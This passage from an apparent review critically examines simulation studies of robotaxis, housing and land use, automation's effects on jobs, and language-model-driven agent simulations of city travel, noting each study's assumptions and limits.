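Total driving rose by 20% or 21% in all three scenarios. The charge did not reduce it, because some drivers switched to riding alone in robotaxis, which were not charged, and robotaxis travelled a larger share of their distance empty. Greenhouse gas emissions rose by 16–18% with petrol robotaxis and fell by 23–26% with electric ones.

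Rodier and colleagues then calculated how the value of each group's daily travel time and costs changed, adjusting for income. The three low-income groups follow the US housing department's definitions, which depend on household size.

| Income group | Robotaxis | With free public transport | With free public transport and charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle and high | +5% | +5% | +2% |
| Low | +11% | +11% | −15% |
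| Very low | +22% | +31% | −27% |
| Extremely low | +394% | +1,139% | −1,028% |
| Everyone | +6% | +6% | 0% |

The percentage changes for the poorest group are probably a poor guide to the size of the benefit. Changes of over 1,000% in both directions suggest a starting value close to zero, where even small sums produce huge percentages, and Rodier and colleagues give no dollar amounts. They also simulated only 1% of travellers to save computing time, so the poorest group may have contained few agents.

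On average, the charge left residents no better or worse off than before robotaxis arrived, but all three poorer groups lost. Richer residents still gained, because traffic moved faster and the model puts a high value on their time. Rodier and colleagues recommend exempting poorer drivers or spending the revenue on cheap transport for them, but they did not test either idea in their scenarios.

The simulation also left out part of access, because agents could not change their destinations or the number of trips they made. In the model, free fares therefore did not help anyone who stays at home because the bus costs too much. Rodier and colleagues accept that these limits would tend to understate driving when travel gets cheaper, but they expect the error to be small because average speeds barely changed. Their argument does not account for prices, which changed a great deal.

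Some of the appeal of robotaxis also came from the assumption that drivers spent 12 minutes looking for a parking space, plus time walking from it, on trips other than to home or work. Fewer drivers would switch where parking is easier.

Rodier and colleagues therefore found some evidence that cheap robotaxis could help poorer residents, but none that they would limit driving.

### Income, age and disability

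Hyland and Ahmed (2023), in *Robo-Taxis Are Likely to Increase Job Accessibility, Especially Among Low-Income Households*, used a logsum to estimate that robotaxis would be worth an average of around $500 a year to commuters in Southern California. Workers without a car would gain the most, low-income workers would gain more than richer ones, and Black and Hispanic workers would gain more on average than white and Asian workers.

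The gains also varied widely among workers without a car. Hyland and Ahmed suggest that some live near good public transport and choose not to own a car, while others cannot afford one and have poor bus service. An average for all carless workers describes neither group well. Inferring something about individuals from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy, and the longer article behind their brief, *Equity Implications of Robo-Taxis on Job Accessibility*, presents agent-based modelling as a way to avoid it.

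The advantage for low-income workers comes from a statistical estimate that they respond most strongly to a commute's time and cost. Expecting them to respond the same way to robotaxis is reasonable, but the simulation cannot confirm that they would.

In *Who benefits from AVs?*, Nahmias-Biran, Oke and Kumar (2021) used the MIT study's three prototype cities to compare two of its scenarios, cheap robotaxis alone and the policy that linked robotaxis to rail. They measured access as a logsum over whole days of activities. They subtracted the logsum a person would have if they could only walk, then converted the difference to dollars by dividing it by the effect of a one-dollar change in travel cost.

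In the sprawling city, access improved in most districts, especially on the outskirts. In the dense, car-dependent city, access improved on the outskirts but worsened in the centre, because robotaxis clogged the streets there. In the transit-oriented city, access worsened in several districts, and the rail policy did worse than robotaxis alone.

The abstract of Nahmias-Biran and colleagues' article describes the rail policy as the best outcome for the transit-oriented city, since children and poorer people could travel more. But people can travel more without having better access, and the results for access do not support the abstract's claim. The researchers calculated access for each person but mapped it by district, and they found no clear link between income and where people lived. The maps therefore do not show whether poorer residents gained access.

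Raising average access can also conflict with making access more equal. Zhou, Le and colleagues (2021) simulated Singapore in *Simulating impacts of Automated Mobility-on-Demand on accessibility and residential relocation* and found that adding robotaxis could raise average access, but not if the city also banned private transport. The ban might still narrow the gap in access between groups.

Nahmias-Biran and colleagues simulated a sprawling city in which people over 64 made 8% of the additional trips when robotaxis offered a cheap door-to-door ride. Older people found the rail policy less attractive because robotaxis took them only to the station, not to their destination. Children and teenagers made 34% of the additional trips under that policy, using robotaxis to reach trains. A city that looked only at total ridership could miss how poorly the rail policy served older residents.

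As in the MIT study, the simulated travellers like robotaxis as much as ride-hailing. This is a strong assumption for an 80-year-old who relies on a driver to help with the door or a bag.

Evidence about disabled people is weaker still. Rodier and colleagues list income, ethnicity and access to a car among the attributes of their simulated residents, but not disability. Every passenger in their simulation boards within one minute, which may be too short for someone who uses a wheelchair. Disabled residents could point this out if they helped build such a model. Until modellers represent boarding times, accessible vehicles and the help some passengers need, a rise in average access is not evidence that disabled people would benefit.

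### When households can move

The residents in these simulations keep the same home, but a service that lasts for decades would influence where people choose to live. *Anticipating Land Use Impacts of Self-Driving Vehicles in the Austin, Texas Region* (Wellik and Kockelman, 2020) cites Peter Muller's history of American cities, in which he found that the built-up area has stayed within about 45 minutes' travel of the centre. As streetcars and then cars made travel faster, the built-up area extended farther out.

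To study this process, researchers connect a transport simulation to a model of housing:

1. The transport simulation calculates travel times between all parts of the region.
2. The housing model advances by a year. Some households form, split up or change jobs, and some look for a new home, weighing its price and quality against the commute.
3. Prices rise where few homes are vacant, and developers build where demand is strong and land is available.
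4. The transport simulation runs again with everyone's new address, and the new congestion affects the next round of moves.

Wellik and Kockelman connected the housing model SILO to MATSim and simulated 27 years in the six counties around Austin. To represent self-driving cars, they halved the weight that households gave to commuting time when choosing a home, reasoning that people could work or sleep on the way. They did not simulate robotaxis as vehicles. A third scenario represented shared self-driving cars by also doubling road capacity, as if each car carried two people instead of one.

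| Final year | No self-driving cars | Private self-driving cars | Shared self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households in the City of Austin | 944,520 | 894,744 | 892,711 |
| Households in the rest of the region | 854,404 | 903,904 | 907,182 |
| Average commute, one way | 38.5 minutes | 41.6 minutes | 39.8 minutes |
| Land still available for building | 245 square miles | 223 square miles | 227 square miles |

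In the Austin study, the centre's 5.3% population loss is a difference between two simulated futures, and the number of households in the city roughly doubled in both. There were a third more commutes longer than an hour with private self-driving cars than without them.

Because MATSim ran only every tenth year, households chose homes using travel times that could be almost a decade old. Wellik and Kockelman also lacked detailed data on land outside the city, so they estimated it from patterns inside the city and multiplied the result by 1.75. They chose that figure because it best matched the planning agency's household numbers for 2015 and its forecast for 2040, so the calibration relied partly on another model's output.

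According to a summary of Zhang and Guhathakurta's *Residential Location Choice in the Era of Shared Autonomous Vehicles*, older people in their Atlanta simulation tended to live nearer the centre to avoid long waits for a car, while younger people moved further out, though still within 25 miles of the core. Cheaper commutes let workers in the simulation choose neighbourhoods with better schools and more amenities. *The interaction between land use and transportation* (Zhang, 2017) likewise reports no spread of housing into rural areas.

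Both the Atlanta and Austin simulations depended on how much less travel time would matter to passengers. *Autonomous Driving and Residential Location Preferences* (2019) reports that the Atlanta researchers valued time in a shared self-driving car at between 0% and 75% of its value in an ordinary car. In another study described in the same review, the city spread out when passengers could use their time productively on long car trips, but people concentrated in the core when self-driving vehicles provided efficient door-to-door transport.

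### Rents and parking

Better access also raises home prices, which affects who can live in the areas that have it. Basu and Ferreira (2020) simulated a year of Singapore's housing market in *Can increased accessibility from emerging mobility services create a car-lite future?* to see what would happen if it became easier to live without a car in one area.

Each day, the computer selects some households to look for a home. A household compares 30 available homes with its current one, estimates how much it values each, and bids on the one whose value most exceeds the asking price. Sellers can accept a bid or wait for a better one, and they adjust their prices to demand. Households that move then reconsider whether to keep a car.

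Basu and Ferreira assumed the improvement in access instead of simulating the new transport service. They modeled three areas and ran each combination of area and assumptions five times. Once buyers placed a higher value on homes in the area, the people who moved in had incomes 5–20% higher on average than the original residents. The newcomers were also more likely to own cars than the households that moved out. Although they made up only about an eighth of the population, they cut the policy's gain in car-free households by roughly half. Basu and Ferreira suggest adding affordable housing in areas with few vacant homes.

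Building homes on land freed from parking could ease the housing shortage. Zhang simulated Atlanta and found that shared self-driving cars could cut parking demand by more than 90%. This result covers only parking demand, and the number of homes that replaced the spaces would depend on landowners, planning rules and whether residents gave up their own cars.

Private self-driving cars would free much less parking. Urbanism Next's *AV's and Residential Preferences (the city will expand…)* describes the Atlanta housing work, and Urbanism Next's research database summarises a related study of households whose members share a self-driving car. In that study, over 18% of households could own fewer cars without changing their trips, which would remove 9.5% of private cars. Each car removed would add about 30 miles of empty driving a day, because the remaining cars would drive themselves between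 family members.

Wellik and Kockelman left parking out of the Austin model, and they say this could bias the result towards the suburbs, because people who no longer need a parking space might find a flat in the centre more attractive. In a survey they cite, 10% of people likely to move soon said self-driving cars would lead them to live further from the centre, while 15% said they would move closer.

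### Whether a ranking is more reliable than the numbers

Most respondents to such surveys have never used the service they are asked about, and few can know how they would feel about a long commute after five years of being able to sleep through it. Errors in these preferences can lead to growing errors in the results of a model that runs for decades. If the outer suburbs would grow by 1% a year but a model projects 2%, it will overstate their size by about 30% after 27 years. Congestion and rising prices may partly correct the error if the model represents them well.

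Modellers often reply that a model's comparisons between policies are more trustworthy than the levels it predicts, because if it overstates traffic in every scenario, much of the error cancels out when planners subtract one result from another. Wellik and Kockelman tell readers to rely only on the differences between their scenarios, because they did not fully calibrate the model for Austin.

A study of Chicago allows a partial test of this claim. In *A Co-Simulation Platform Coupling Land Use, Transportation, and Building Energy*, Nair, Jiang and colleagues (2026) joined the housing and jobs model UrbanSim to the transport simulator POLARIS and projected the region to 2045. UrbanSim moved households and jobs every year, partly according to how many jobs people could reach from each census block, and POLARIS updated travel times every five years.

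One scenario raised the share of people working remotely on a given day from 8% to 29%. Another charged drivers 6 cents a mile. Nair and colleagues then repeated each scenario using the baseline pattern of homes and jobs. The table gives the change in total driving in 2045.

| Area | Remote work, homes and jobs fixed | Remote work, homes and jobs respond | Driving charge, homes and jobs fixed | Driving charge, homes and jobs respond |
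|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region | −12.4% | −12.5% | −2.7% | −2.9% |
| Cook (includes Chicago) | −7.8% | −8.3% | −2.5% | −3.0% |
| DuPage | −14.5% | −14.1% | −3.0% | −2.8% |
| Kane | −15.4% | −15.1% | −3.5% | −2.9% |
| Kendall | −18.9% | −19.5% | −3.7% | −5.5% |
| Lake | −18.3% | −17.0% | −2.6% | −1.9% |
| McHenry | −22.1% | −21.5% | −2.9% | −2.8% |
| Will | −16.6% | −16.6% | −2.2% | −2.9% |

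Remote work cut driving more than the charge in every county, whether homes and jobs were held fixed or allowed to respond. This was an easy test, because remote work cut driving about four times as much as the charge across the region. The ranking of counties by how much the charge reduced driving was less stable. Cook County had the second-smallest reduction when homes and jobs were fixed, but the second-largest when they responded. A planner deciding which county would benefit most from the charge could therefore get a different answer from each version.

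Both versions also use the same travel preferences, so an error in those would affect them both. UrbanSim responded to remote work only through travel times. It did not simulate households moving further out because they no longer commute, which is probably the most direct way that remote work affects where people live. Nair and colleagues plan to add this, and regard the direction of their results as more informative than the size.

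Errors are least likely to cancel when they affect one policy more than another. In Los Angeles, a mistake about how much people dislike sharing a ride would change the results for robotaxis much more than those for free buses. In the abstract of their Austin study, Wellik and Kockelman write that households in the shared scenario gave commuting time 25% less weight than today, but in describing their method they write that households gave it 25% of today's weight. The second version would make people much more willing to live far from work, so the study cannot settle whether shared or private self-driving cars would spread Austin out more.

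## Simulations of automation and jobs

In most of the simulations described so far, residents keep their jobs regardless of the new technology, but many planners also want to know which jobs will disappear. Researchers often start with job exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could technically do, and map it city by city. These maps involve no simulation, and they differ on which cities are most at risk.

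### Three maps of exposed cities

To calculate a city's exposure score, researchers typically multiply the number of workers in each occupation by that occupation's exposure score, add up the results and divide by the total number of workers. *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?*, by the Tufts University research group Digital Planet, uses Abilene, Texas, as an example. Abilene has 50 chief executives with an exposure score of 0.63, which adds 31.5 to the total. The total for all occupations is 31,890.5, and dividing it by the city's 63,940 workers gives a score of 0.50.

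Frank, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Small cities face greater impact from automation*, did a similar calculation for 380 American metropolitan areas. They took their automation scores from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who had asked experts whether 70 occupations could be automated and then used machine learning to extend the answers to about 700. The 50 smallest cities had an average score of 0.65 and the 50 largest had 0.60. Cashiers, who score high, are more common in small cities, while software developers, who score low, are more common in large cities. With a second, more cautious set of scores, small cities still scored higher, but the trend with city size was less than half as steep.

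Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs matched more than 24,700 AI patents to nearly 18,000 job tasks. Heller reports in *Yes, AI will reshape American cities, but not equally* that many of the places most at risk were mid-sized cities that depend on one sector, such as Dalton, Georgia (carpets), and Rochester, Minnesota (health care).

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, found a third pattern for generative AI, which writes text and code. In *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*, it reports that over 30% of workers could see at least half of their tasks affected. According to Route Fifty's *'Not your parents' automation'*, the most exposed areas include San Francisco, Seattle, New York and Boulder, Colorado. Frank and colleagues also listed Boulder as notably resilient, because its score was lower than its size, income and mix of jobs would predict.

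Much of the disagreement arises because the groups had different technologies in mind. Brookings itself published a map in 2019 showing rural areas as the most vulnerable. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI and American Dynamism* explains that the earlier study extrapolated from the automation of routine work between 1980 and 2016, whereas generative AI is good at non-routine office work. The next table uses invented scores to show how this difference can reverse a ranking.

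| | Town with 70 cashiers and 30 developers | City with 40 cashiers and 60 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Older automation (cashiers 0.9, developers 0.1) | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Generative AI (cashiers 0.3, developers 0.8) | 0.45 | 0.60 |

The Nokia researchers also expected disruption in New York, Seattle and San Francisco, so their map partly matches the Brookings map. They worried more about places like Dalton because workers there have few other industries to turn to. Exposure scores do not measure what happens after a job changes or disappears.

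A high score does not mean that jobs will disappear. Frank and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which seemed likely to replace bank tellers. The machines made branches cheaper to open, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose. Tellers spent more time on work such as investment advice.

### Following workers from job to job

An agent-based model of the labour market can represent processes that an exposure score leaves out, such as workers losing jobs, looking for others, competing with one another and sometimes failing to find work. *Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) presents such a model, in which workers move around a network of 464 occupations.

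Each occupation is a node. The link from one occupation to another is stronger if more American workers made that move between 2010 and 2017. The researchers also set a probability that someone who changes jobs stays in the same occupation, which is 55% in an earlier version of the study, *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019).

The model then repeats the following steps, each round representing a little under seven weeks in the earlier version:

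1. Some workers lose their jobs at random, and some vacancies open at random. If an occupation has more jobs than employers want, additional workers lose theirs. If it has too few, additional vacancies open.
2. Every unemployed worker applies for one vacancy.
3. Each vacancy that has applicants goes to one of them, chosen at random. The other applicants stay unemployed, and vacancies without applicants stay open.

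The probability that an unemployed worker from occupation *i* applies to occupation *j* is

*q*ᵢⱼ = *v*ⱼ·*A*ᵢⱼ / Σₗ *v*ₗ·*A*ᵢₗ

where *v*ⱼ is the number of vacancies in occupation *j* and *A*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link. Suppose a dispatcher's links are 0.55 to dispatching, 0.30 to clerical work and 0.15 to driving, and these occupations have 10, 20 and 40 vacancies. Multiplying gives 5.5, 6 and 6, so the dispatcher is about equally likely to apply to each, although driving has four times as many vacancies as dispatching.

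In the third step, workers compete for vacancies, so a worker's prospects depend on how many other people have been pushed towards the same jobs. If an occupation receives one application per vacancy, about 63% of applicants get a job on average, because some vacancies attract several people and others attract nobody. With three applications per vacancy, the share falls to about 32%.

### The automation shock

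Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues represented automation by changing how many workers employers want in each occupation. They used Frey and Osborne's scores as the share of an occupation's working hours that machines take over, and assumed that everybody's working week shrinks enough to keep the total number of jobs constant.

Suppose an economy has 100 clerks and 100 carers, and machines take over 40% of the clerks' hours. The remaining work equals 160 of the old jobs. If 200 people share it equally, each works 20% fewer hours, and employers need 75 clerks and 125 carers. Clerk jobs fall by 25 instead of 40, and carer jobs rise by 25.

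The change follows an S-shaped curve over 30 years, and most of it happens within about ten. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran the model with the observed network and with a hypothetical one in which every worker can move to any occupation equally easily.

| | Observed network | Every move equally easy |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment before the shock | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| Unemployment at its peak | 6.7% | 4.7% |
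| Long-term unemployment before the shock | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Long-term unemployment at its peak | 2.6% | Nearly unchanged |

Unemployment rises in the simulation even though the total number of jobs never falls. Jobs disappear and open in different parts of the network, and people need time to move between them. Some never find a short route, so long-term unemployment (more than 27 weeks without work) rises too. Unemployment later settles at 5.1%, slightly below its starting level, because the growing occupations have more links to one another.

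### Why workers with equal exposure fare differently

Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both have an automation score of about 0.72. During the shock, long-term unemployment rises by 21% among dispatchers but falls by about 17% among pharmacy aides, who can move fairly easily into growing occupations.

Automation can also harm workers whose own jobs seem safe. Childcare workers and electricians have exposure scores below 0.2, but their long-term unemployment rises because people from automated occupations apply for the same vacancies. Long-term unemployment falls among statistical technicians, who score above 0.6. A retraining budget based on an exposure map would favour the technicians over the childcare workers, although the childcare workers need it more in this model.

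With the Frey and Osborne scores, low-wage occupations were more likely to do worse in the observed network than in the imaginary one, while almost all high-wage occupations did better. A different set of scores, which rates how suitable each occupation is for machine learning, showed no significant link with wages. Overall unemployment did not noticeably change with these scores either, because they are similar for most occupations and so few jobs shift between occupations. A city trying to predict whether its unemployment would rise would therefore get opposite answers from two respectable sets of scores.

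The researchers also tested a form of retraining by adding links between pairs of occupations that involve similar activities, where long-term unemployment was rising sharply in one and falling in the other. The new links reduced the harm. This result is useful for choosing which occupations to connect, but an added link is an optimistic way to represent a training course, since courses cost money and some people will not finish them.

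### How far to trust the network model

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues adjusted their model until it reproduced the relationship between vacancies and unemployment in the United States from 2008 to 2018, and they acknowledge that they may have fitted that curve too closely. When they set two of the main parameters by another method, the exact figures changed but the overall findings held. The earlier version also reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and observed moves between occupations. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers built the model's links between occupations from those same observed moves.

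Several assumptions matter more for a city. Wages do not adjust, so an employer who can't fill a vacancy never raises the pay. The list of occupations and the links between them stay fixed, which rules out new kinds of work. Workers can take a job anywhere in the country. The most important assumption is that the total number of jobs stays constant, which excludes the overall loss of jobs that many people fear. When the researchers let the total fall in a separate test, the shock displaced more workers in every occupation.

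The model is therefore better evidence about who will struggle to find new work than about how many people will be out of work. Even the ranking of occupations depends on workers continuing to move between occupations as they did from 2010 to 2017. If AI automates several office occupations that workers often move between, some of those moves may no longer be possible.

*Universal resilience patterns in labor markets* (2021) applied a harsher shock to the job networks of individual cities, including Chicago. Every occupation with an automation score above a chosen threshold disappears at once. All its workers become unemployed, and nobody else can move into it. As the threshold falls, the network loses links as well as jobs, so displaced workers have fewer occupations to move into. Cities responded differently to the same rule, but such a sudden shock is more like a factory closure than ten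 years of gradual change.

### A model in which firms adopt generative AI

In the network model, the researchers decide in advance how fast automation spreads. Aparicio, Aparicio and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Impact of Generative AI Using an Agent-Based Model*, tried to make the spread of AI part of the simulation. Their model has individuals, businesses and a government:

- Individuals acquire education, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their skills follow from their education.
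- Businesses adopt generative AI faster when people have more skills.
- The government increases regulation until it matches the level of adoption.

Employment depends on whichever is smaller, the supply of skilled labour or the demand for it, up to a fixed maximum. The two central equations are

d*A*/d*t* = *γ*·(1 − *A*)·*S*
*D* = *γ*·(1 − *A*)

Here *A* is the level of AI adoption between 0 and 1, *S* is the level of skills, *γ* is the rate at which businesses learn and *D* is the demand for labour.

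Aparicio and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 1,000 steps with 100,000 agents. Education and skills levelled off, adoption kept growing, and regulation followed it with a delay. Employment fell at first and then stabilised.

Employment falls because of the second equation, in which more AI always means less demand for labour. If *γ* is 0.1, demand is 0.1 when no business uses AI, 0.05 when 50% do and 0.01 when 90% do. The model does not let AI lower prices and increase sales, as cash machines did for bank branches. Adoption cannot exceed 100%, so demand eventually has almost no room left to fall. Aparicio and colleagues suggest that employment stabilised because of safety nets or government policies, but the equations include neither.

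In the model, regulation rises in response to adoption, but it does not appear in the equations for adoption or employment, so stricter regulation would not change the number of jobs. The model also has no occupations, so it cannot represent workers losing one kind of job and looking for another. Aparicio and colleagues recommend retraining and income support for displaced workers, but their simulation did not test either policy.

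Little of the model is fitted to data. The researchers vary several learning rates at random, compare the general shape of the results with earlier literature, and leave estimating the parameters from real statistics to future work. A council could use the model as an example of how to represent a link between skills, adoption and jobs, but despite the paper's title, it is too early to use it for prediction.

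### Project Iceberg and its 151 million workers

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes Project Iceberg, a platform that represents 151 million American workers as agents, each with an occupation, skills and a location in one of about 3,000 counties. The team, from institutions including MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also listed more than 13,000 AI tools and used a language model to match each tool to the skills it can perform. People reviewed the results.

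The index measures the share of wages that pays for skills AI tools can technically perform. If tools could perform a fifth of an accountant's skills, weighted by importance, and the accountant earned $60,000, $12,000 would count as exposed, even if the employer had never bought such a tool.

Chopra and colleagues report that the skills exposed to AI in computing and technology jobs, where people already use it heavily, are worth 2.2% of national wages, or about $211 billion. Adding administrative, financial and professional work raises the figure to 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion. The difference is largest in some industrial states. In Tennessee, exposure is 1.3% for computing and technology jobs alone and 11.6% with the other work included, largely because factories and supply chains employ many office staff.

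States with similar total exposure can differ in which industries are exposed. Iowa's exposure of 12.2% is spread across many industries, whereas finance and technology dominate Virginia's 12.5%. Chopra and colleagues therefore sort states into "distributed" and "concentrated" groups and recommend different strategies for each. The states differ less than one might expect from these labels. By their measure of concentration, exposure in the most distributed state is as concentrated as if it were divided equally among about seven industries, compared with about five in the most concentrated state.

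The researchers also report two tests of the method. In the first, 85% of common career moves were between occupations that the index treats as similar. The skill profiles and the career moves both came from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, so they are not fully independent. In the second, the researchers sorted states into three groups by exposure, and again by use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The two sortings put 69% of states in the same group, compared with about a third expected by chance. The second test used only the narrow measure of exposure (2.2%), and neither test checks the headline figure of 11.7%.

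### Why the index is not a forecast of job losses

Chopra and colleagues say that the index does not predict job losses, adoption timelines or net employment effects. They compare it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows where earthquakes could happen but not when. Employers may replace people, reorganise their work or ignore the tools, depending on costs, regulation and other factors. Researchers need payroll and hiring records to find out what employers actually did.

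The 11.7% is also closer to an upper limit than to a near-term forecast. The index assumes that if AI can perform a skill in one occupation, it can perform it in others, so Chopra and colleagues call the result an upper bound, although they describe their estimates as conservative elsewhere in the paper. The figure excludes robots and covers tools available in 2025, so better tools would raise it.

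The agents matter less to these results than one would expect from the project's publicity. Fast Company reported that Prasanna Balaprakash, one of the project's leaders, called the platform a "digital twin for the U.S. labour market". The published index is a weighted sum, like Abilene's score, and an analyst could calculate it from a table of occupations, wages and skills. In a simulation, the agents would respond to one another, for example by retraining or competing for vacancies. Chopra and colleagues leave the simulation results to future work, so the paper provides no evidence about how a training programme would perform.

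Fast Company also reported that Tennessee, North Carolina and Utah were using the index to prepare for changes in the workforce. Tennessee published its first AI plan on 24 November 2025 and sent it to the governor and legislative leaders, according to the State of Tennessee's *Tennessee Sets Bold Course for AI Leadership* (2025). The index's co-authors include a member of North Carolina's legislature and staff of Utah's AI policy office. Their involvement may have made the index more useful to officials, but it also means that the two states' use of it is not an independent endorsement.

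A state could reasonably use the index to decide where to look first. Officials in Tennessee who had prepared only for factory robots might start asking manufacturers about their accounts departments. The index doesn't measure how quickly firms will adopt the tools or which jobs displaced workers could move into, which officials would also need to know to decide how many training places to fund.

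### The missing model of one city

A search found no model from 2025 or 2026 that combines AI-driven job changes with housing or commuting in a single city, although one may exist. Several models cover some of these parts. *SimCity* (2025) simulates a growing city month by month, with households that have skills, savings, a home and possibly a job, but its subject is urban development. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on work, describes a simulation that uses language models to simulate the decisions of 8.4 million New Yorkers about whether to take part in the labour force. The Chicago study by Nair and colleagues simulated both homes and jobs moving in response to remote work, but not people losing their jobs to AI.

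Applying the hiring rule of del Rio-Chanona and colleagues to an invented region with 100 unemployed people and 100 vacancies shows that location could make a large difference.

| | Unemployed people | Vacancies | People hired in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can reach every job | 100 | 100 | 63 |
| Town, if nobody can commute | 80 | 40 | 35 |
| City, if nobody can commute | 20 | 60 | 17 |

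If nobody can travel between the town and the city, the region fills 52 vacancies instead of 63, with the same people and jobs. A cheap robotaxi or a faster train could recover some of the lost hires. So could affordable homes in the city, if people from the town were willing to move. But if many people in the town lost their jobs at once, house prices there might fall, and owners might no longer be able to afford to leave. To estimate these effects, modellers would need to connect a network of occupations to a housing and transport model like the ones for Austin and Chicago, and find out how far people who lose their jobs are willing to travel or move for a new one.

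## Simulations whose agents are language models

In most of the models described so far, a researcher decides in advance how each simulated person chooses a route, a home or a job. Since 2023, some researchers have instead used a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make those choices. They describe a person and a situation in words, ask the model what that person would do, and carry out the answer in the simulation. An early example, Generative Agents, put 25 such characters in a virtual town, according to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025). Later projects have simulated thousands or millions of people, some of them in simulations of real cities.

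### How a language-model agent makes a choice

Designs vary, but a typical simulation repeats the following steps:

1. Researchers draw a person from survey or census data and describe them in words. This description is the agent's persona. An example prompt in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) tells the model to pretend to be a married woman aged 35 to 44 who lives in a Mexican city, speaks Spanish at home and has never had a job.
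2. The program looks up the agent's memory, such as how long yesterday's trip took.
3. It combines the persona and the memory with a description of the situation, such as the time, the weather and the available routes.
4. The language model chooses what to do, often from a list of options.
5. The program carries out the choice, updates the traffic and the agent's money, and adds the experience to the agent's memory.

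In a conventional model, a fixed utility rule replaces the fourth step, like the points that MATSim subtracts for travel time and fares.

When an agent chooses by a rule that weighs time and money, a modeller can estimate the weights from data and see exactly why the agent chose as it did. But the rule leaves out a passenger's feeling of being unsafe in a driverless car unless the modeller adds a term for it and finds a weight. A language model can respond to that worry if the agent's persona mentions it. The modeller then doesn't have to choose a weight, but also cannot look up how much the worry affected the choice.

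*LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025) reports a small experiment in which 40 language-model agents learned from congestion as they commuted for 20 days, choosing between two routes. A trip took 20 + 3*f*₁ on the first route and 40 + *f*₂ on the second, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of agents on each. On the first day, all 40 agents took the first route, which is faster when empty, so each trip took 140. Some then tried the other route, and the numbers settled once the two travel times were equal. The formulas give equal times of 65 with 15 agents on the first route and 25 on the second.

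A modeller could find that answer with one line of algebra, and agents with a simple learning rule would come close to it. The experiment therefore shows that language models can handle a standard problem, but not that they make more realistic choices than a formula does.

### Generative Traffic Agents in Berlin

In *GTA*, Lämmer, Colley and Ebel (2026) built Generative Traffic Agents, a system to help planners screen new ideas before paying for surveys. They drew agents from a national travel survey, Mobility in Germany 2017, and used its weights to get the right number of each type of person. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 wrote a short personality sketch for each agent and then planned the agent's day.

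The program sent agents to the nearest suitable building for each activity. SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that tracks individual vehicles, calculated the trip's duration by car, by bicycle and on foot, and public transport routes came from timetables. The language model received these options, along with examples of how to reason about them, and picked one. In a full run, SUMO then simulates the traffic and repeatedly adjusts the routes as roads fill up.

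Lämmer and colleagues simulated 35,769 Berliners, about 1% of the population. They simulated traffic only in the district of Wedding, because the road network for the whole city would have needed too many manual corrections. In Wedding, 8,680 agents represented about 87,000 residents.

The agents' overall choice of transport was close to the survey, in which Berliners made 34% of trips by car, 27% on foot, 25% by public transport and 15% by bicycle. The simulated shares were within 1 percentage point for walking and 2 for public transport, and the largest error was below 7 points. Richer agents drove more and used public transport less, as in the survey, but the trips themselves matched less well.

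| Share of trips | Survey | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 metres | 12.0% | 2.9% |
| 500 metres to 1 kilometre | 12.4% | 6.9% |
| 5 to 10 kilometres | 16.7% | 23.9% |
| 10 to 20 kilometres | 13.4% | 20.8% |
| Under 5 minutes | 1.3% | 13.9% |
| 30 to 45 minutes | 19.9% | 13.0% |

The simulation produced too few short-distance trips but far too many short-duration trips. One likely reason is that the citywide travel times did not account for congestion.

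Lämmer and colleagues judged the size of these errors by comparing Berlin's survey results with those of the 15 other German states. Only Hamburg's mix of transport was closer to Berlin's than the simulated mix was, but all 15 states, including largely rural Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, were closer on trip lengths and durations.

The good match on transport choice is not fully independent evidence. Lämmer and colleagues took the personas from the same survey they used for the comparison, and they chose the nearest-building rule because it best matched the survey's trip lengths. The survey had also been public for years before Meta trained Llama 3.1, so the training data may have included reports of its results. Official traffic counts in Wedding were a more independent check. The simulation reproduced the morning peak, though later and sharper than the real one, and had almost no traffic at night.

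Lämmer and colleagues designed their system to test policies and new technologies, and its prompts can include a fare change, but their published results cover only ordinary days in Berlin. The agents also have no memory from one day to the next, so they could not get used to a robotaxi service or give up on it after a bad ride. Lämmer and colleagues see such simulations as tools for generating ideas and do not think they can replace empirical studies.

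### AgentSociety and realistic movement

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a more general platform, *AgentSociety*. According to the *Agentic Large Language Models* survey, the platform has simulated more than 10,000 agents, and its builders used it to study political polarisation, the spread of inflammatory messages, universal basic income and hurricanes.

Each AgentSociety agent has needs, such as hunger, energy, safety and company, that change during the day. The language model plans actions to meet the most pressing need. If an agent has to travel, the language model chooses a type of place and how far to look, but a formula picks the destination by giving each candidate the weight

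*w* = *ρ* / *d*²

where *ρ* is the density of places at that distance and *d* is the distance. Suppose a hungry agent is choosing between a café 1 kilometre away, where the density is 10, and one 4 kilometres away, where it is 40. The weights are 10 and 2.5, so the agent goes to the nearer café 80% of the time. A fixed rule therefore still does part of the work.

*When Plausible Is Not Realistic* (Santos, Viana and Silva, 2026) compared AgentSociety and a related simulator, CitySim, with data on real people's movements in Greater Paris and Shanghai. The simulators got some of the overall mix of activities right but did badly on trip lengths, flows between areas, time spent in each place and the order of activities.

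Part of the problem was a software fault. When a need prompted a trip, AgentSociety could choose any place on the map, so a hungry agent might travel a long way to somewhere unrelated to food. Someone reading the agent's plan for the day would probably not have noticed, because the plan was sensible and the program did not record which places agents visited. Santos and colleagues had to add that record.

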